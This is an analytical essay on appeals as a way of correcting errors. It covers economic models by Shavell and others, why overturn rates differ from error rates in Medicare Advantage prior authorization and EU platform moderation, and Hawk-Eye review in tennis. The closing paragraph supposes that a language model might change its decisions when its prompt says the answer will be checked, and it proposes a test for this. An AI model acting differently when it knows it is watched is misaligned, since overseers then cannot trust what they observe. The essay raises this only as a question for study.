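Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, built an economic argument for appeals on this point. It concerns courts, but the reasoning carries over to any decision that the losing side can appeal:

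1. People who lose often know whether the decision was wrong.
2. Appealing costs them money, time or trouble.
3. The reviewer is more accurate than the first decision maker, and reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones.
4. An appeal is therefore worth its cost to someone who has suffered an error, and not to someone who hasn't.
5. Reviewers see only a small share of all cases, and errors are common among them. Appeals can therefore correct errors more cheaply than extra care over every first decision.

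The fourth step holds when

chance of reversing a right decision × value of winning < cost of appealing < chance of reversing a wrong decision × value of winning

Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim is worth $400, an appeal takes $60 worth of time and trouble, and the reviewer reverses 80% of wrong denials and 10% of correct ones. An appeal would bring in $320 on average for a patient with a wrong denial and $40 for a patient with a correct one, so only patients with wrong denials appeal. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, point out that appeals cannot create new errors in this situation. The reviewer never sees a correct decision, so the damage rate is zero.

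The separation is unlikely to be that clean, but a partial one is still useful. In the earlier example, a clerk who reviews only the 68 denials that drew complaints would see 30 wrong ones. A clerk who picks denials at random would have to review about 600 to see as many, because only 5% of all denials are wrong.

### Should a reviewer treat the appeal itself as evidence?

*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 1995) objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, a judge who knows this should reverse every appealed decision without reviewing it. But then people with right decisions would appeal too, because they would be sure to win. Both chances of reversal in the inequality would be 100%, so the two amounts would be equal and no cost could lie between them.

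Shavell had anticipated the problem in his article and proposed that rules of procedure forbid judges from counting the fact of an appeal as evidence. Schwartz thought this was inadequate, since a judge who wants to be right has a reason to break the rule as soon as the appeal arrives. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) attributed the criticisms to the assumption that appeals judges consider only what happened at trial, and did not find them a problem. Chopard and colleagues agree with Shavell, arguing that real appeals courts reconsider the whole case and don't reverse automatically.

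*Appealing judgments* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) models an appeals court that learns something from the defendant's choice to appeal and combines it with its own information. This seems closer to how a sensible clerk would treat a complaint, as a reason to look harder but not as proof.

An insurer could enforce Shavell's rule more easily than a court can. If software reviews the appeals, the insurer can mix appealed denials with others and leave out any sign of who requested the review. The fact that someone appealed then can't influence the result, although a newly attached discharge letter might reveal the appeal.

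Schwartz also objects that, in comparing appeals with better first decisions, Shavell lets people choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach the first court as given. People also choose whether to bring a case, and a more accurate first court would presumably attract fewer hopeless ones. Schwartz concludes that the model overstates what appeals add. The point also applies to insurers, since doctors might stop requesting treatments that a reliable first review would be certain to refuse.

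### Errors that nobody appeals

The argument holds only for errors that somebody has a reason to report. In a lawsuit, either side can appeal if it loses. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) also considers cases where only one party can appeal, such as a person contesting a benefit award by the US Social Security Administration. Nobody then challenges errors in that person's favour.

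In health insurance, people mostly appeal denials, not approvals. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 50 claims and wrongly approves 200. If appeals reversed 60% of the wrong denials and caused no new errors, the total would fall from 250 errors to 220. Even if appeals corrected every wrong denial, the 200 wrong approvals would remain. Finding those takes an audit or an opposing party with a right to object.

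### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. It is often the only figure available, and people often mistake it for the share of all decisions that were wrong.

One example of this difficulty is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide cover under Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many services require prior authorization, so the insurer must approve them before the patient receives them. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

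Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials. If every reversal was right, and every denial that survived an appeal was right too, then

share of denials that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × share of unappealed denials that were wrong

Nobody reviewed the unappealed denials, which make up 88.5% of the total. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 97.8%, if every one was mistaken. The overturn rate of 80.7% lies inside this range, but these figures don't show that it is the error rate for all denials.

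If Shavell's argument is right, the true figure should be towards the lower end, because people who were wrongly denied are more likely to appeal. But illness, not knowing about the right to appeal, and the effort involved may also stop wrongly denied people from appealing.

The same calculation is possible for particular services. The table uses two 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay from the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and rehabilitation. The appeal rates for the last two services come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute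 Care* (2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for very few services.

| Requests | Share of denials that patients appealed | Overturn rate | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
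| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95% |

Appeals reversed 17% of all nursing care denials and 13% of all long-term hospital care denials. Among only the denials that patients appealed, the reversal rate was more than twice as high for nursing care. Patients appealed hospital denials at twice the rate of nursing care denials, so the hospital appeals probably included more weak cases.

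The contractor naviHealth handled half of all the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's report, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge, a trade association for providers of care to older people, mistakes this figure for an overall error rate in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, where it asks why insurers may use contractors whose algorithms or AI tools "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency". But naviHealth denied only 14% of requests. If patients appealed its denials at the overall rate of 18%, insurers reversed about 17% of its denials, or 2.4% of all its decisions. The true error rate may be a good deal higher, but we can't infer that from the 97%. The inspector general concluded more cautiously that some patients had wrongly gone without care, and that the unappealed denials were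 a cause for concern.

### Reversals of decisions that were right

The lower end of the range assumes that every reversal corrected an error. One reason to doubt this is that, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. A denial that was right given the incomplete file counts as an error only if it is judged against the full facts, and anyone who wants to improve the software needs to know which standard is being used.

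An insurer may also grant appeals to protect its ratings. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published star rating. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them rather than take that risk. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects the low number of appeals.

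Medicare Advantage's rule that upheld denials go automatically to an outside reviewer may also make insurers check their own denials more closely, a suggestion KFF attributes to the inspector general. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 overturn rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, neither of which has such a rule. However, the overturn rate would also rise if insurers were simply giving in to appeals, and the rate alone can't distinguish this from closer checking.

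The fall from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is not evidence of a trend, because the later figure covers six large insurers instead of all of them, counts only non-urgent requests, and weights each insurer by its membership rather than by its number of appeals. Reversal rates also varied widely among insurers in the 2025 data. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%.

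### What a random audit adds

To learn how many unappealed denials were wrong, someone has to review a random sample of all denials, appealed or not. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reviewed such a sample from 15 of the largest insurers. The auditors drew 250 prior-authorization denials from the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible. Billing-code specialists checked each one against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the medical records when the case depended on whether the patient needed the treatment.

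An estimated 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Appeal records alone would have shown only that the figure for 2019 was between about 6% and 98%. More than 80% of appealed denials were overturned that year, so using the overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated errors about sixfold.

In one of the wrong denials, an insurer refused an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall, because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, and the physicians noted that an X-ray might not show the injury. The insurer reversed the denial on appeal. Another insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years.

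The audit also suggests that insurers reversed about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months, equal to 2.8% of all denials. Most of those reversals followed an appeal. Appeals corrected few errors because few people appealed, since insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that anyone appealed.

Combining these figures with KFF's gives a rough test of Shavell's premise. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials. If appeals of wrong denials make up 2.8 of those 7.5 percentage points, people appealed about 21% of wrong denials and 5% of correct ones. People with a good case appealed perhaps four times as often as those without one, but most of them didn't appeal.

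The comparison also casts doubt on the reversals. On appeal, insurers reversed at least 6% of denials that year, about twice the auditors' figure of 2.8% for denials that were both wrong and reversed. If these figures were exact and comparable, about half of the reversals would have gone to requests the auditors would have refused, and appeals would have introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. But the interval around the 2.8% extends to 5.7%, which would remove nearly all of the discrepancy. The two datasets also cover different insurers and periods, and new documents may have justified many of the reversals. Still, these figures don't establish that appeals reduced the number of errors by the auditors' standard, and they show that a high overturn rate isn't enough to establish it either.

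The audit may have missed some wrong denials, because a single physician could close a case by finding the treatment unnecessary, while three had to agree that it was necessary. It may also have overcounted them, because insurers may apply clinical criteria of their own, and the inspector general could not tell from the official guidance whether some of the denials that broke Medicare's rules were nevertheless allowed. The auditors looked only at denials, so the report contains no estimate of wrong approvals.

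They also examined refusals to pay doctors and hospitals for care already given. About 18% of these were wrong, and insurers had reversed roughly 35% of the wrong ones within three months. The reversal rate may be higher here because those appealing included hospitals, which have staff who deal with insurers every day, but the samples are too small to be sure of the difference.

An appeal can correct one decision without fixing the fault that caused it. In one case, an insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and so treated the provider as outside the insurer's network. The provider would have recovered $108 by appealing. The insurer found the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

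### How much of this was automated?

These figures describe appeals against insurers, and only some of the first decisions came from software. KFF's data are totals for each insurer's contract and don't separate automated denials from those made by staff. The 2022 audit attributed most of the wrong payment refusals to human error during manual review and faults in claims-processing systems, but didn't estimate how many each caused. LeadingAge refers to naviHealth's algorithms and AI tools, but the 97% figure covers all of the contractor's appealed denials, whether or not software produced them.

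The role of software is clearer in WISeR, a trial that since January 2026 has used AI to evaluate prior-authorization requests for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes government records that report delays, denials of care and harm to patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing. Reports of harm show that errors happen but not how often, so a random audit like the one in 2019 would be especially useful here.

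### Appeals against online platforms in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people contest a company's fully automated decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects, and ask for human intervention. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision about their content or account, first with the platform and then before an independent body.

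Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to online platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

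The Commission's announcement doesn't give the number of decisions that users could have appealed, so even a minimum error rate can't be calculated from it. It also counts human and automated decisions together. The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These indicators are more direct evidence of error than overturn rates, provided that a platform bases them on a random sample of its decisions and not on its appeals.

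Only a tiny fraction of disputes reach the independent bodies, and the users who persist are likely to have stronger cases, so the higher overturn rate there doesn't show that the platforms' own reviewers miss half of all errors. The independent reviewers may also be stricter with the platforms, or better at judging cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much an overturn rate depends on which cases are counted. The Centre is one of the independent bodies, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In another 7,378 cases, the platform supplied no content and the Centre decided for the user by default. The Centre rightly reports these default decisions separately, because including them would raise the overturn rate to 88% without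 identifying any more errors.

The mix of cases also affects the overall rate of disagreement. Nearly half of the reviewed cases were about alleged hate speech that a platform had left online. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and in 48% of all the others combined.

In those cases, a person who reports a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, and the person who wrote it can appeal if the platform removes it. Someone therefore has a reason to contest either kind of wrong decision, as in a lawsuit. The Centre overturned 63% of the decisions to leave content up and 52% of the decisions to remove it. If only the people who wrote the posts could have appealed, the larger group of reversals would not have happened. Health insurers have no equivalent of the person who reports a post.

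### Does the prospect of an appeal change the first decision?

Appeals might also prevent errors. In Shavell's 2006 model, an adjudicator prefers an incorrect decision, both sides know the correct one, and either can appeal at a cost. Suppose the correct compensation for an injury is $100,000 and an appeal costs each side $10,000. The claimant will appeal any award below $90,000, and the defendant any award above $110,000. An adjudicator who would like to award $60,000 therefore awards $90,000, which is just enough to prevent an appeal.

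The decision is still wrong, but by $10,000 instead of $40,000. Nobody has appealed, so the improvement cost nothing. Random checks on adjudicators could have a similar effect, but somebody would have to carry them out. In this model a well-functioning appeal system has no appeals and no reversals, which is another reason not to judge first decisions by the number that reviewers overturn. When adjudicators can't predict who will appeal, some appeals occur, and the system may cost more than it is worth.

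Cheaper appeals work better in this model because they narrow the range of awards that nobody contests, and Shavell concludes that the state should pay the whole cost. In the 1995 argument, by contrast, appeals must cost enough to deter people whose decisions were right. An operator that makes appeals free, as Appeals Centre Europe does for users, strengthens the threat of appeal for the first decision maker but also gives the reviewer more weak cases.

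One-sided appeals are also a problem in the model, because a first decision maker who dislikes reversals can always avoid them by being generous. If only the claimant could appeal, the adjudicator who wanted to award too little would still raise the award to $90,000, but one who wanted to award $150,000 could do so without risking reversal.

Chopard and colleagues argue that appeals can make first decisions worse. Their decision maker chooses how much effort to put into a case, and cares both about getting it right and about not being reversed. Let H be how much an uncorrected error troubles the decision maker, z the embarrassment of a reversal, and q the chance that an appeal corrects the error. Then

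cost of an error to the decision maker, without appeals = H

cost of an error to the decision maker, with appeals = (1 − q)H + qz

If H is 10, z is 4 and appeals correct half of all errors, the cost of an error falls from 10 to 7, and with it the reason to take care. If z is 14, the cost rises to 12. So appeals make conscientious people relax and vain people work harder. (The full model is about criminal trials and includes the effect of accurate verdicts on crime, which can strengthen or weaken the result.)

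Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare the first judge to someone typing a message on a phone with autocorrect, which fixes most mistakes, occasionally ruins a correct word, and makes a noise the boss can hear. They consider Chopard and colleagues' result too extreme because it assumes that nobody appeals correct decisions and that the first judge's work doesn't affect the accuracy of the appeal. When a reviewer relies on facts the first judge gathered, the judge's careful work also protects correct decisions from being wrongly reversed. In their model, every judge works harder when appeals exist if the judge's effort improves the appeal court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own.

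In a later laboratory experiment, reported in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, Feess and Sarel (2018) found evidence that three things matter: embarrassment at being reversed, concern for the right result, and the link between the first judge's effort and the reviewer's accuracy. For automated decisions, the third suggests that the first decision maker has more reason to keep a good file when the reviewer works from it than when the reviewer starts afresh.

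There is also some evidence from real judges. In *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (2016), Berlemann and Christmann used case records from a German trial court and found that easily observed features of a case predict whether someone will appeal. Judges tended to put less effort into cases that were unlikely to be appealed, even among cases of similar complexity. If insurers' staff behave the same way, patients who seldom appeal would get both less careful first decisions and fewer corrections.

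### Line calls in tennis

Researchers can rarely measure how introducing a review changes first decisions, because they need to know which decisions were right both before and after the review began. They can do this in professional tennis because, at some tournaments, the Hawk-Eye camera system was already recording before players could use it to challenge calls. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call that a ball landed in or out. Hawk-Eye then shows where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and its result replaces the official's call in front of the crowd.

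*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles matches from before the change with 589 from after it. The study reconstructed the officials' first calls, including those that no player challenged, so its error rates avoid the selection bias in appeal records.

| Balls | Change in the share of wrong first calls under review |
|---|---|
| Just out (within 20 mm of the line), called in | +8.6 points |
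| Just in (within 20 mm of the line), called out | −4.1 points |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 points (standard error 0.8) |

Officials became more willing to call a close ball in. Their overall accuracy may have improved slightly, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.7 points fewer errors to 0.5 points more, which is compatible with no change and counts against a large decline in accuracy. These results don't support the fear that officials would take less care because the cameras would catch their mistakes.

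The most likely explanation is that officials were avoiding the mistake that was more awkward to correct. Overturning an "in" call ends the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which invites a second argument. Within matches, after Hawk-Eye exposed an error, officials also shifted their close calls away from that kind of error, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out".

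Tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without review, the estimated shift remained sizable but was less precise. They also cite 2026 research showing that, under baseball's new challenge system, uneven pressure from challenges shifted umpires' decisions during games.

The mix of errors changed even though both players can challenge a call, because officials found one kind of reversal more unpleasant than the other. Whether this change makes review more valuable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if all remaining errors are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the officials' response justifies spending about 32% more on review than if they had kept calling as before. If a wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out", the response makes review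 worth less.

Similarly, an insurer's staff may approve more borderline claims, some of them wrongly, because they fear having a denial reversed. Fewer denials would then be overturned, which would look like an improvement in the appeal records. Detecting the wrongful approvals would require reviewing a sample of decisions that includes approvals.

The tennis officials, German judges and laboratory subjects were all people, so their responses are poor evidence about software. A program with fixed rules makes the same decision whether or not anyone can appeal. Its operator can still respond, for instance by lowering the approval threshold after a run of reversals, which could shift the mix of errors as the officials did. A language model might change its own decisions if its prompt includes a statement that someone will check its answer. To test this, researchers would need to give a model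 the same cases with and without that statement, and count wrong approvals and wrong denials separately before any review.
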